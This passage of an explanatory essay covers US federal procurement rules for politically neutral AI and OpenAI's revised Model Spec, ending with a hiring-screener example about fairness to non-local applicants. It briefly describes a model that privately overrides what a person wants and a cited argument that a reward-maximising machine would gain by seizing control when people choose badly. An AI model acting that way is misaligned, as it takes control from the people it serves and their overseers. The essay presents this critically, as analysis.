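The US government has set a standard for the language models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lays down two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply these principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy instructed its contracting officers in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). Vought's guidance does not cover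 national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the guidance mainly requires disclosure and does not ban any particular model. But an agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

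A government has good reason to want software that does not favour a party, because it serves voters of every party. But it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. This wording would cover a hidden instruction to favour one party, but probably not a lean that a model picked up from web pages, although a reader would see the same slanted answer in both cases. The guidance also includes no measure of neutrality, so two agencies could look at the same test results and disagree.

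### OpenAI's stated values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. The document now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

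The new text warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why this restraint matters. In an appendix, they argue that a machine that simply maximised a person's inferred reward would gain by taking control whenever the person chose badly. If it had inferred the wrong reward, the person would lose control and get something they never wanted. Asking the person lowers that risk, but it also lets some people make mistakes that the machine could have prevented.

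Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds many of the new examples too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, and contrasts the Model Spec's rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Outsiders can check rules more easily, but a good character might cope better with cases that nobody foresaw. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

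### Who speaks for the outsiders

Under OpenAI's approach, a screener could show the manager that several rejected outsiders had better work samples than the locals on the shortlist, and prompt the manager to say whether that was intended. The manager might realise it was a mistake, or might think it over calmly and still want no outsiders. That would be a real preference, but it could still be unfair. Even sincere loyalty to the town could be unfair, and perhaps illegal, if nearly all the applicants from some ethnic group lived elsewhere.

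The outsiders are neither the developer nor the user, so they give the model no instructions. They depend on the law and on whatever protection OpenAI's boundaries and its values of care and harm minimisation provide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants more people to help shape AI, but it still writes the Model Spec itself. The Pittsburgh food charity went further by giving donors, volunteers and recipients a share in its decisions. An employer that doesn't want to go that far could at least state in its job advertisements that it prefers local people. Outsiders would then know why they were at a disadvantage and could challenge the policy.
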